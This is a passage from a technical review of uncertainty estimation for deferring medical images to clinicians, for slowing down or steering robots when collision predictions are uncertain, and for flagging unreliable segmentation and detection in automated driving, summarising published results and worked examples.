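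The learned methods improved at first but got worse once they deferred more than about 15% or 40% of the images. One of them mostly deferred patients with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Small changes in the cost setting also caused large jumps in the deferral rate. Thresholds on the softmax output, on a Bayesian neural network and on SWAG worked as intended. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during training, did best on images with added noise or blur.

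Unlike the other uncertainty methods, Monte Carlo dropout steadily lost balanced accuracy as it deferred more images. This may be partly because Wundram and Baumgartner applied dropout only after the last pooling layer, near the end of the network, and made just 10 passes. A threshold for the Bayesian neural network would have been hard to set because its uncertainty values were so small that a usable threshold would have differed from a useless one only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

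The comparison is limited evidence against learned deferral. No human readers took part, and both learned methods were trained with a fixed penalty for deferring rather than with a human's answers. In the terms of Madras and colleagues, these models learned to reject cases, not to defer to a particular reader. The study shows that training a network to reject cases is fragile, but it leaves open how well a rule would work if it accounted for where doctors are weak.

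Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, did use radiologists' answers. They found only one suitable public dataset, with 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different images, so they had to combine the radiologists' answers into those of one imaginary reader. This reader was right on 91.9% of findings without assistance and 92.3% with it, while the AI was right on 92.0%. Standard learned deferral reached 92.0%, no better than using the AI for everything.

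Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the rule could choose among the AI, the unassisted reader and the assisted reader. It referred 38% of the findings to the reader. But a version that used only the type of finding, not the image, also reached 97.5%. A hospital could print that version on a card listing the best of the three options for each of the 14 types. Adding image features did not improve accuracy, perhaps because 324 images are too few to learn a finer rule.

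Learned rules also assume that the human's performance stays the same. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They simulated a radiologist who tires over each day and recovers less towards the end of the week, and tested deferral on chest X-rays. Standard learned deferral had an average AUC of 0.792. A version that tracked the radiologist's recent correct and wrong answers reached 0.836, and one with a separate defer output for each part of the day reached 0.837. Using the time of day therefore worked about as well as tracking recent answers, at least for a radiologist whose fatigue follows a regular pattern. Mou and colleagues exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital would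 probably be smaller.

A change of staff may be less of a problem. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to UK radiologists whose decisions it had not learned from, it improved each one's sensitivity or specificity. CoDoC learns clinicians' average performance at each score, which probably differs less between colleagues than their individual strengths do.

Tracking individual clinicians has other drawbacks. The hospital learns whether a clinician was right only on the cases the system defers to them, so a system that has stopped deferring to a tired radiologist can't detect the recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the records to monitor staff.

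Thresholds are easier to audit because a hospital can write two numbers into its protocol, and anyone can check later whether a patient's score fell between them. Such checks matter because the deferral rate alone would not have revealed the fault in the method that mostly deferred patients with glaucoma. CoDoC and the system of Leibig and colleagues remain easy to audit while taking human performance into account, since they fit a few cutoffs to records of real decisions. They cannot treat two patients with the same score differently, but no study has shown that being able to do so is worth the extra complexity on the small datasets of human readings now available.

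## Robots that slow down or keep their distance when collision predictions are uncertain

A drone heading for a wall has to change course within about a second, whereas a clinician can read an uncertain image hours later. Robotics researchers have therefore mostly used uncertainty to change the robot's movements rather than to call for a person. When its collision predictions are uncertain, a robot can slow down, keep further from the obstacle or back off to a safer position.

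### How uncertainty enters the plan

Most of these robots use model-predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and replans constantly:

1. List possible sequences of movements for the next second or two, such as flying straight ahead at 1 m/s or turning left at 0.5 m/s.
2. Predict the outcome of each sequence and give it a cost. Slow progress towards the goal raises the cost, and so does a risk of collision.
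3. Carry out only the first movement of the cheapest sequence.
4. Take new sensor readings and start again.

In the second step, uncertainty is added to the predicted penalty for a collision. This requires no threshold, because the robot changes its speed or path as soon as the addition gives another sequence a lower total penalty.

A penalty for disagreement between passes makes the robot act as if a collision were more likely than the network predicts. As with referral, disagreement is used because predicted probabilities are least reliable in unfamiliar surroundings.

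### Kahn and colleagues: slower when the networks disagree

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) presents such a cost function for robots that learn to avoid obstacles by trial and error. A robot must collide sometimes to learn what causes collisions, so the aim was to keep those collisions slow. The network takes a small greyscale camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and predicts the probability of a collision within the next one to two seconds. After each round of flying or driving, the researchers add the new data to the old and retrain the network.

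The uncertainty comes from dropout combined with bootstrapping, an older statistical technique. Bootstrapping creates several training sets by picking examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, until each set is as large as the original. Each set leaves out about 37% of the examples and contains others more than once. A separate network is then trained on each set. The networks tend to agree on situations that are common in the data and disagree on rare ones. A deep ensemble, by contrast, usually trains all its networks on the same data, and they differ because they start from different random weights.

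Kahn and colleagues combined dropout with bootstrapping because dropout alone underestimates uncertainty and a few bootstrapped networks estimate it inaccurately. They used 50 networks in simulation but only 5 on real robots, which had little time to compute each step.

**The pessimistic probability.** Let $f$ be the network's raw score, which the sigmoid function $L(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ turns into a probability. If $\bar f$ is the average score over all networks and dropout passes and $s$ is the standard deviation, the planner uses the collision probability

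$$\tilde p = L(\bar f + \lambda s)$$

A larger multiplier $\lambda$ makes the robot more cautious, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores uncertainty.

The method adds the standard deviation to the average raw score before applying the sigmoid, because the sigmoid is almost flat at both ends and hides differences there. Suppose half the passes give a raw score of −8 and the other half −4. These become probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.018, and their average plus two standard deviations is 0.03. The average raw score plus two standard deviations is −6 + 2 × 2 = −2, which gives a probability of 0.12. A robot in a new environment needs this extra caution when every pass predicts a safe path but the raw scores differ widely.

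The planner multiplies $\tilde p$ by a collision cost that grows with the square of the speed, so this cost is four times as high at 2 m/s as at 1 m/s. The robot can therefore lower the product by slowing down, without changing direction.

The following example is illustrative. Let the average raw score be −2, the multiplier 2, the target speed 1.6 m/s and the collision weight 2. If the cost of missing the target speed is the squared difference, the total cost at speed $v$ is

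$$(v-1.6)^2 + 2\,\tilde p\,v^2$$

This is smallest at $v = 1.6/(1+2\tilde p)$.

| Standard deviation of the raw score | Pessimistic collision probability | Best speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.29 m/s |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.20 m/s |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.94 m/s |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.65 m/s |

The average prediction is the same in every row, but the best speed falls by half. The example treats $\tilde p$ as independent of speed, but the real planner computes it separately for each of the drone's 190 combinations of speed and direction.

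A simulated drone learned to fly past a cylindrical obstacle at a target speed of 0.5 m/s. Without the uncertainty term, it had fast collisions during training but came close to the target speed by the end. Adding the term made its collisions slower, though a large multiplier on the term delayed learning and worsened the final performance.

Any penalty that slows a robot down may make its collisions gentler, so Kahn and colleagues ran a control in which a constant replaced the uncertainty. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but performance dropped sharply. This is unsurprising, because adding 100 to any plausible raw score gives a collision probability of practically 1, in open space as well as in front of an obstacle. Raising the collision weight without using uncertainty did not reduce collisions.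 These results are good evidence that the uncertainty estimate contained information about the surroundings, although Kahn and colleagues tested no constant between 10 and 100 and ran the control only in simulation.

The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around a single obstacle using only its camera. Training started from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. A pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the researchers counted each takeover as a collision. They completed five training runs with the uncertainty term multiplied by 2 and five without the term. With the term, the drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but it took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 m/s and performed worse at the end.

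The other robot was a one-tenth-scale model car, which the researchers allowed to hit obstacles at full speed. With a multiplier of 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than without the uncertainty term, and it drove about as fast. By the end of training, both versions completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision. Each version had only two training runs of about 15 minutes, so the reduction in crashes could well be due to chance.

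### Lütjens and colleagues: steering away instead of slowing down

Slowing down or stopping is not always safe, for example on a highway or near someone who is trying to cause a collision. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, raise this objection and do not tie the uncertainty penalty to speed. Their simulated vehicle has to get past a moving pedestrian. It compares 11 headings and chooses the one with the lowest value of

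$$200\,\mathrm{Var}(p) + 25\,\bar p + 2\,t$$

where $\bar p$ is the average predicted probability of a collision, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ its variance across passes and $t$ the estimated time to the goal.

Suppose the direct route has an average collision probability of 0.1 and a variance of 0.05, and a detour has 0.2 and 0.005. Without the variance term, the vehicle would take the direct route. With the variance term included, the two collision terms add up to 12.5 for the direct route and 6 for the detour. If $t$ is in seconds, the vehicle takes the detour unless it adds more than 3.25 seconds.

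The estimates come from five bootstrapped networks with 20 dropout masks each. Computing these 100 predictions took an average of 32 milliseconds per step on a small cloud computer, which is fast enough for a robot to replan many times a second.

Lütjens and colleagues trained the networks with clean sensor data and then corrupted the data in four ways. They compared their planner's collisions with those of a planner trained in the same way but without the variance penalty.

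| Sensor data | Variance, summed over the 11 headings | Collisions with the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Pedestrian's velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| Pedestrian's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The variance of a probability is at most 0.25, so the sum over 11 headings can't be much higher than 2.75. A value of 2.41 means the passes were split almost evenly between predicting that a collision was certain and predicting that there would be none. When observations were missing, the penalty did not reduce collisions, but the planner took longer to reach the goal without it.

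Lütjens and colleagues compute the variance from the probabilities that the sigmoid outputs, so disagreement among very low probabilities has little effect on the planner. Kahn and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem.

The method failed in the situation the paper uses to introduce it, an encounter with an uncooperative pedestrian. When the researchers trained the vehicle on pedestrians who help to avoid collisions and tested it on others who don't, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the uncooperative pedestrians may have resembled the training data, because cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line when they are far from the vehicle, and that dropout's overconfidence may also have contributed.

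Unlike a corrupted sensor, an uncooperative pedestrian can produce ordinary inputs, because their position and velocity may be normal even though they will react differently to the vehicle. Networks all trained on cooperative pedestrians can therefore agree on the wrong prediction, much as the retinal networks may have agreed on wrong diagnoses of Indian photographs.

*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) handles unexpected behaviour without relying on a neural network. A filter compares another robot's movements with several motion models, and its estimates become more conservative when none of the models fits well. In a hardware test of such a mismatch at a small intersection, the robot crossed with at least 26 centimetres of clearance. One crossing is little evidence, but the approach responds to the kind of change that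 the pedestrian networks missed.

### Later tests on physical robots

*Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) developed the approach into ORACLE, a planner for a small drone with a depth camera. For each of 64 sequences of movements, ORACLE predicts the collision cost with five dropout masks and adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average. It discards sequences whose cost is too far above the lowest, then picks the remaining one closest to the direction of the goal. Nguyen and colleagues separate the two steps because progress towards the goal can outweigh a likely collision when both are combined in one score. Each round of planning takes about 47 milliseconds on the drone's own computer.

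In simulation, neither ORACLE nor a version without uncertainty collided in 20 flights among familiar obstacles with perfect motion estimates. With new obstacles and wrong estimates of the drone's own motion, ORACLE collided in 10 of 20 flights and the other version in all 20. This comparison doesn't show how much dropout contributed, because ORACLE also accounts for possible errors in the motion estimates.

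The real drone flew through corridors with unfamiliar obstacles and along 110 metres of an underground mine near Trondheim. These flights show that a planner trained entirely in simulation can work outside it. The drone made no matching flights without the uncertainty terms, so the benefit of caution on the real drone is unknown.

*Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) adapts ORACLE's collision network for a forest drone. The drone completed all 15 flights in moderate and dense forest and 12 of 15 in very dense undergrowth. The researchers made several changes at once, including better depth images, a separate safety check and a wider safety margin around the drone during training. The wider margin makes the drone keep its distance from every branch, however certain the prediction, so we can't credit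 the success of these flights to uncertainty estimates.

Two studies of robot arms compare methods more directly. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained an arm to insert a USB connector. Before each movement, a network estimates both the risk of a safety violation and its own epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. If either exceeds its threshold, a recovery controller trained on human demonstrations guides the arm to a safer position. Like Kahn and colleagues, Shithil and Liu calculate uncertainty before the sigmoid. Across this task and two simulated ones, SEVI had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery methods, which typically respond only to predicted risk. Some of this gain may come from SEVI's better risk predictions rather than its response to uncertainty.

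The other arm played Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used disagreement within an ensemble to detect movements with unpredictable consequences. Their safety filter treats these movements as dangerous and replaces them with safer ones. They tested it by replaying 50 recorded sequences of movements that had toppled the tower. Fewer ended in failure with this filter than with one that recognised only known dangers.

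### Excessive caution

A study has to report how much work the robot gets done as well as how often it collides, because a robot can avoid collisions by not moving. Kahn and colleagues warn that a robot with overly pessimistic estimates would be "perpetually scared", and they suspect this is one reason their real drone performed worse with the uncertainty term. Another possible reason is that a cautious robot may never try the movements that would lead it to a better route.

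Lütjens and colleagues dealt with this second problem by starting training with a negative penalty, which rewards uncertain movements, and gradually making it positive. In a difficult test, training with a constant penalty got stuck at a policy that collided in 80% of runs, while the gradual change led to a better policy. This works in simulation, where collisions do no damage, but it conflicts with the aim of Kahn and colleagues, who wanted real robots to be most careful early in training.

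Before the real Jenga test, Seo and colleagues measured the trade-off in simulation. From each of 1,000 starting positions, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known dangers only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known dangers and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
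| Known dangers and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The filter based on total uncertainty had the fewest failures, but the arm completed fewer tasks with it than without any filter. Seo and colleagues attribute the drop to aleatoric uncertainty, which makes the filter block movements whose outcome is merely noisy. Total uncertainty can be the better choice for referring medical images, because a noisy image may cause a wrong diagnosis, but a robot that stops for all noise may never finish its task.

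*DUGM-R* (2026) found a milder trade-off on a small wheeled robot in corridors, offices and a reception area. When a recovery behaviour took over in risky situations, collisions fell from five to one in 24 runs, but in three runs the robot reached the goal after the 45-second time limit. If the recovery behaviour had no effect, a reduction at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

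Many planners add uncertainty directly to the cost of a path. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026), for example, adds the variance of the predicted traction to the cost of each off-road path. This penalty doesn't depend on the surroundings, so the robot avoids uncertain movements even in an empty field, where a skid would do no harm.

Alternatively, a robot can keep further from obstacles when its predictions are uncertain. *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems* (2026) increases a robot's minimum distance from another robot when the other's predicted path is uncertain. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) widens the margin around a pedestrian more in the directions where the pedestrian's position is less certain. With greater uncertainty, the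 robot reacts earlier but takes a longer path.

In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to a full-size off-road vehicle. A network predicts how far the vehicle might stray from its planned path over the next five seconds. At each moment, the planner checks several positions, headings and speeds within that range and uses the highest penalty among them. The same uncertainty has a much larger effect between two trees than in an open field, so the vehicle drives fast in the open and slows down for gaps. It covered about 3.3 kilometres of varied terrain at an average of 6.2 m/s.

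Gibson and colleagues had found direct penalties on uncertainty hard to tune, because uncertainty is unavoidable at high speed. Earlier versions of their software instead limited the vehicle's speed near hazards. Those limits were too conservative overall, yet the vehicle still rolled into a ditch at a narrow gap that it got through with the new planner.

The new planner was also too cautious at first. Its predictions did not account for the vehicle's later course corrections, so the uncertainty grew too large to allow fast driving or passage through tight spaces. The researchers reduced the uncertainty with hand-tuned settings, and they could adjust the remaining caution with one multiplier. Lowering the multiplier from 2 to 1 raised the average speed on a trail of about 1.9 kilometres from 9.5 to 10.75 m/s, with one run at each setting.

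The network estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, so it may not become more cautious on unfamiliar ground. In a muddy field, the vehicle slid sideways at about 5 m/s. The planner had not predicted this because it did not use the ground's appearance to estimate grip. During the slide, the planner left extra room to the side, and the vehicle hit nothing.

The choice of threshold may matter more than the method of estimating uncertainty. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robot either carried out its chosen movement or switched to a cautious fallback. The researchers compared seven uncertainty estimators, with thresholds set so that the robot carried out its chosen movement equally often with each. The decisions typically agreed in more than 99% of cases. Changing the threshold had a much larger effect than changing the estimator. The simulation offered only three movements through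 a narrow passage, so the result may not hold for robots that plan continuous paths.

Robots controlled by large general-purpose AI models can also be too cautious. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that some models struggled to complete tasks on a physical robot when people were present, although the same models managed similar scenes in simulation.

Slowing down gives a robot more time but not necessarily the information it lacks. *Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (2026) therefore treats uncertainty separately from risk for a robot moving an object that blocks its view. The robot avoids the obstacle when the predicted risk of collision is high and moves to get a better view when uncertainty is high.

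## Flagging unreliable perception in automated driving

Kahn and colleagues' robots predicted the probability of a collision directly from a camera image. Some driving networks also map camera images directly to steering, but automated cars usually have a perception network that describes the scene and a planner that uses the description to choose a speed and a path. If the network labels a tyre on the carriageway as road, the car will drive into it. An uncertainty score that is high on the tyre could prevent this by marking the label as likely to be wrong.

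### Labels for pixels and boxes around objects

Segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class, such as road, car or person. Many networks in this field learn from Cityscapes, a collection of 5,000 hand-labelled street images, mostly from German cities, with 19 training classes. An uncertainty map is an image of the same size that shows the uncertainty score of each pixel. With Monte Carlo dropout, engineers compute each score separately.

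Object detection draws a box around each object and gives the box a probability for every class. A box can be uncertain in its label, in its position, or in both. Researchers in both fields measure agreement between a predicted region $A$ and the true region $B$ by intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter than the Dice coefficient. Two regions of equal size that share two thirds of their area have a Dice coefficient of 0.67 but an IoU of 0.5. For segmentation, researchers usually report the mean IoU over all classes.

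### Bayesian SegNet and the split into two kinds of uncertainty

In *Bayesian SegNet*, Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015) made early use of dropout to estimate uncertainty in street scenes. They averaged the softmax outputs of repeated passes to label each pixel, and used the variance across passes, averaged over the classes, as the uncertainty. Dropout after every layer slowed learning too much, so they used it only in the deep layers in the middle of the network.

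On CamVid, a set of road scenes with 11 classes, the network labelled 86.7% of all pixels correctly. Accuracy was 89.5% when the least confident tenth of pixels was excluded, and 98.5% on the more confident half. The least confident tenth therefore contained about 29% of the errors, about three times as many as a random tenth would. Kendall and colleagues don't report these figures for ordinary softmax confidence, so the experiment shows that confidence estimated with dropout can be used to find errors, but not that dropout is necessary.

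Uncertainty was high mainly at the borders between classes, on distant or partly hidden objects, and on classes that look alike, such as cyclists and pedestrians.

The approach also improved the labels, but most of that gain came from training with dropout. In a smaller version of the network, mean IoU was 46.4% without dropout and 55.7% with dropout used in training but not in testing. Averaging 50 passes raised it only to 55.8%.

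Kendall and Gal then combined dropout with a separate estimate of noise. For a continuous quantity $y$, such as the distance to a car, the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and also a variance $\sigma^2$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2\right]$$

Predicting a larger variance reduces the error term of the loss but increases the logarithmic term. For an error of 2 metres, the loss is 2 if the predicted variance is 1 and 1.19 if it is 4. For an error of 0.2 metres, the corresponding losses are 0.02 and 0.70. The network therefore learns to predict a high variance for inputs on which it tends to make large errors, and nobody has to label the noise.

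With $T$ passes, the total variance is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2$$

If three passes place a car at 38, 40 and 42 metres, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 2.67. Their sum gives the distance a standard deviation of 1.9 metres. For pixel classes, the softmax output already represents the noise, so the network doesn't have to predict a variance.

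### Mukhoti and Gal: scoring a map patch by patch

No data set contains the true uncertainty of a pixel, so an uncertainty map has no correct answer to match. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, instead test whether a network is accurate where it is certain. They divide each image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. A patch counts as accurate if the network labels more than half of its pixels correctly, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds the mean over the validation images. Every patch then falls into one of four groups: accurate and certain ($n_{ac}$), accurate and uncertain ($n_{au}$), inaccurate and certain ($n_{ic}$), or inaccurate and uncertain ($n_{iu}$). The groups give three metrics:

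$$p(\text{accurate}\mid\text{certain}) = \frac{n_{ac}}{n_{ac}+n_{ic}}$$

$$p(\text{uncertain}\mid\text{inaccurate}) = \frac{n_{iu}}{n_{ic}+n_{iu}}$$

$$\mathrm{PAvPU} = \frac{n_{ac}+n_{iu}}{n_{ac}+n_{au}+n_{ic}+n_{iu}}$$

PAvPU stands for "patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty" and is the share of patches in the two desirable groups.

Mukhoti and Gal applied the metrics to DeepLab-v3+, then a leading segmentation network, on the Cityscapes dataset. One version used ordinary dropout at a rate of 50%, and another used concrete dropout, which learns the dropout rates during training.

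| Network | Score | p(accurate given certain) | p(uncertain given inaccurate) | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Entropy | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.656 |
| Dropout | Predictive entropy | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.786 |
| Concrete dropout | Predictive entropy | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.803 |
| Dropout | Mutual information | 0.963 | 0.672 | 0.827 |
| Concrete dropout | Mutual information | 0.967 | 0.707 | 0.853 |

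Concrete dropout was slightly better than ordinary dropout throughout, and it also segmented better, with a mean IoU of 79.1% against 78.1%. The published figure for a comparable deterministic DeepLab-v3+ is 79.1%, so estimating uncertainty hardly reduced accuracy.

Combining the three metrics gives the number of false alarms. Out of 1,000 patches, dropout with predictive entropy flagged about 285. About 205 of these, or seven in ten, were false alarms because the network had labelled them correctly. Dropout missed about 9 of the 90 inaccurate patches. The deterministic network flagged about 385 and missed 29 of 99, so dropout was clearly better at this threshold.

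PAvPU alone is a poor measure of how well a system flags errors. A system that flags nothing has a PAvPU equal to the share of accurate patches, which is about 0.91 here and higher than every value in the table. PAvPU is also higher for mutual information than for predictive entropy, although mutual information missed about a third of the inaccurate patches while raising fewer false alarms. A system that must not overlook errors would do better with predictive entropy.

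### Gustafsson and colleagues: from synthetic streets to real ones

When a network is trained and tested on Cityscapes, the test streets are much like the training streets. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) made the test harder by training only on computer-generated streets and testing on the 500 real validation images of Cityscapes. They compared dropout with deep ensembles, using as many dropout passes as ensemble members, up to 16, and repeated every experiment several times.

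Ensembles and dropout both ranked errors better and became better calibrated with more samples, but the ensembles improved faster. The ensembles were clearly overconfident with few members and became slightly underconfident as more were added. Dropout stopped improving while it was still somewhat overconfident.

The difference was larger in a second task, where a network fills in a sparse distance map from a laser scanner. With more samples, the ensembles became better calibrated and dropout became less so. Gustafsson and colleagues attribute the ensembles' success to their random starting weights, which lead the members to different peaks of the posterior. Dropout instead samples variations of one trained network. The researchers concede that careful tuning might close the gap on a particular task.

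### Boxes that have to be matched before they can be averaged

Averaging is simple in segmentation because pixel 1,000 is the same pixel in every pass. But a detector returns a new list of boxes each time, in no fixed order and often of a different length. Engineers must match the boxes that belong to the same object before they can calculate how much the predictions for it vary between passes.

Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, were the first to do this with dropout. Their method has four steps:

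1. Run the image through the detector up to 42 times with dropout on and collect all the boxes. In one example, a single pass gave 9 boxes and 42 passes gave 393.
2. Group boxes that overlap with an IoU of at least 0.95. The 393 boxes formed 29 groups.
3. Average the class probabilities and the coordinates in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the averaged probabilities and reject the group if it exceeds a threshold.

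The overlap requirement is so strict that two identical boxes 100 pixels wide, offset sideways by 3 pixels, stay in separate groups because their IoU is only 0.94. One object's boxes therefore often end up in several groups, but looser thresholds merged neighbouring objects in cluttered scenes.

The aim was to reject unknown objects, meaning those of classes absent from training. The test set had 30,000 rendered images of indoor scenes with 182 kinds of object, 100 of them unknown. An open-set error occurs when the detector accepts an unknown object as a known one. The F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of accepted detections that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of known objects found.

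| Detector | F1 score | Open-set errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no threshold | 0.220 | 18,331 |
| Ordinary, entropy threshold | 0.227 | 12,638 |
| Dropout, 10 passes, at the ordinary detector's F1 | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| Dropout, 42 passes, at the ordinary detector's F1 | 0.220 | 9,256 |
| Dropout, 42 passes, at its best F1 | 0.309 | 32,034 |

At equal F1, dropout roughly halved the errors on unknown objects, but an entropy threshold on a single pass had already removed 31% of them. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the dropout detector found many more known objects than the ordinary detector but also accepted 75% more unknown ones. The safety benefit therefore depends on where engineers set the threshold, and the threshold that maximises F1 is wrong for a car.

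How boxes are grouped also matters. *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (Miller, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) compared four clustering methods with several similarity measures. Some combinations detected known objects less well than an ordinary detector without dropout. The best rule grouped boxes only if they had an IoU of at least 0.95 and the same most probable class.

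The rejection tests used two sets of images with unknown objects. One set held everyday photographs with no objects from the 20 known classes, and the other held underwater scenes. The tests measured uncertainty error, which is the average of the share of correct detections rejected and the share of wrong detections accepted, at the threshold that makes this average lowest.

| Detector | Everyday photographs | Underwater scenes |
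|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.5% | 16.2% |
| Dropout, weakest of the four clustering methods | 22.7% | 12.7% |
| Dropout, best grouping rule | 17.8% | 9.9% |

Unknown objects in familiar surroundings, the kind a car will meet, were harder to reject. A street scene with a shopping trolley resembles the training images much more than a picture of a fish does. Tests on images very unlike the training set therefore overstate how well an uncertainty score would work on the road.

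### Uncertain boxes from laser scans

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018) trained a lidar vehicle detector on 9,918 frames from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and tested it on 2,010 others. The detector represents each three-dimensional box by the 24 coordinates of its eight corners. Forty dropout passes give the epistemic uncertainty, and another output predicts a noise variance for each coordinate.

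Aleatoric uncertainty about a box's position grew with the vehicle's distance (a correlation of 0.54), because few laser points reach a distant car. It was also higher for hidden corners than for corners facing the scanner. Epistemic uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with distance (−0.03) but was higher for badly placed boxes. Feng and colleagues also noticed high epistemic uncertainty about the class of trucks and vans, which were rare in the training data, and of detected vehicles that did not exist.

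Predicting the noise slightly raised the detector's F1 score, from 0.634 to 0.651, when a correct box needed an IoU of at least 0.5. Dropout passes alone lowered the score to 0.625 and ran at 0.3 frames per second, far too slow for driving.

### Whether unknown obstacles show up as uncertain

An object that fits none of the network's classes is a harder case than a truck, which is at least a vehicle. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene in which a leading segmentation network labels a tiger as a person with high confidence.

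Their benchmark ranks pixels by uncertainty and checks whether the pixels of unknown objects come first. One part uses Cityscapes images with objects such as cows and sofas pasted in, and some of these images also have artificial fog. Another part uses photographs of real objects lying on roads, from the Lost & Found collection. The main measure is average precision, which summarises the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects as the uncertainty threshold for flagging is lowered. Random scores would give an average precision equal to the share of all pixels that belong to unknown objects.

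| Score | Average precision, real objects | Average precision, pasted objects | Mean IoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3% | 2.5% | – |
| Softmax confidence | 1.8% | 12.9% | 80.3% |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9% | 15.4% | 80.3% |
| Dropout, mutual information | 9.8% | 48.7% | 73.8% |

Dropout was much better than softmax scores on both sets, but it was still poor on real objects. A threshold that caught 95% of those objects' pixels would also have flagged 38.5% of all other pixels. The dropout network segmented ordinary scenes less well, too. Some of that loss may come from its smaller base network, since Mukhoti and Gal saw a drop of only about one point.

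Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) tested dropout on more varied images in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and got a less favourable result. Their obstacle test has 327 photographs of roads with 31 kinds of object on them, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Some photographs show night scenes or dirty or snowy roads. Only pixels on the road count, and a random score would have an average precision of about 0.3%. An obstacle counts as found if the flagged area overlaps it by more than 25% on a measure similar to IoU.

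| Method | Average precision | Road flagged to catch 95% of obstacle pixels | Obstacles missed, of 388 | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.7% | 16.6% | 255 | 1,494 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.7% | 50.6% | 351 | 2,782 |
| Ensemble | 1.1% | 77.2% | 335 | 3,758 |
| Image resynthesis | 37.2% | 4.7% | 286 | 743 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 136 | 151 |

Dropout missed nine out of ten obstacles and did worse than the softmax confidence of a single pass. The ensemble had the lowest average precision in the table, although ensembles were better calibrated than dropout in Gustafsson and colleagues' experiments. Good calibration on known classes evidently doesn't ensure that a method will detect unknown ones.

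The road surface may explain why dropout beat softmax confidence in one benchmark and lost in the other. The Lost & Found images come from the same camera setup as Cityscapes, and dropout also won on them in Chan and colleagues' own tests, by 36.2% to 30.1%. Their new photographs show many other surfaces. A score that rises for anything unfamiliar will rise for snow and dirt as well as for a tree stump, and the 2,782 false detections fit this explanation.

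The most successful methods, image resynthesis and maximised entropy, did not rely on disagreement between passes. Image resynthesis redraws the scene and looks for differences from the original. Maximised entropy trains the network on additional images of other objects and rewards it for spreading its probabilities evenly across the classes for those objects. The choice of images seems crucial. When Blum and colleagues tried the same idea with the unlabelled regions of Cityscapes, average precision on real objects was only 1.7%. These results date from 2019 and 2021, so they may understate what newer networks can do.

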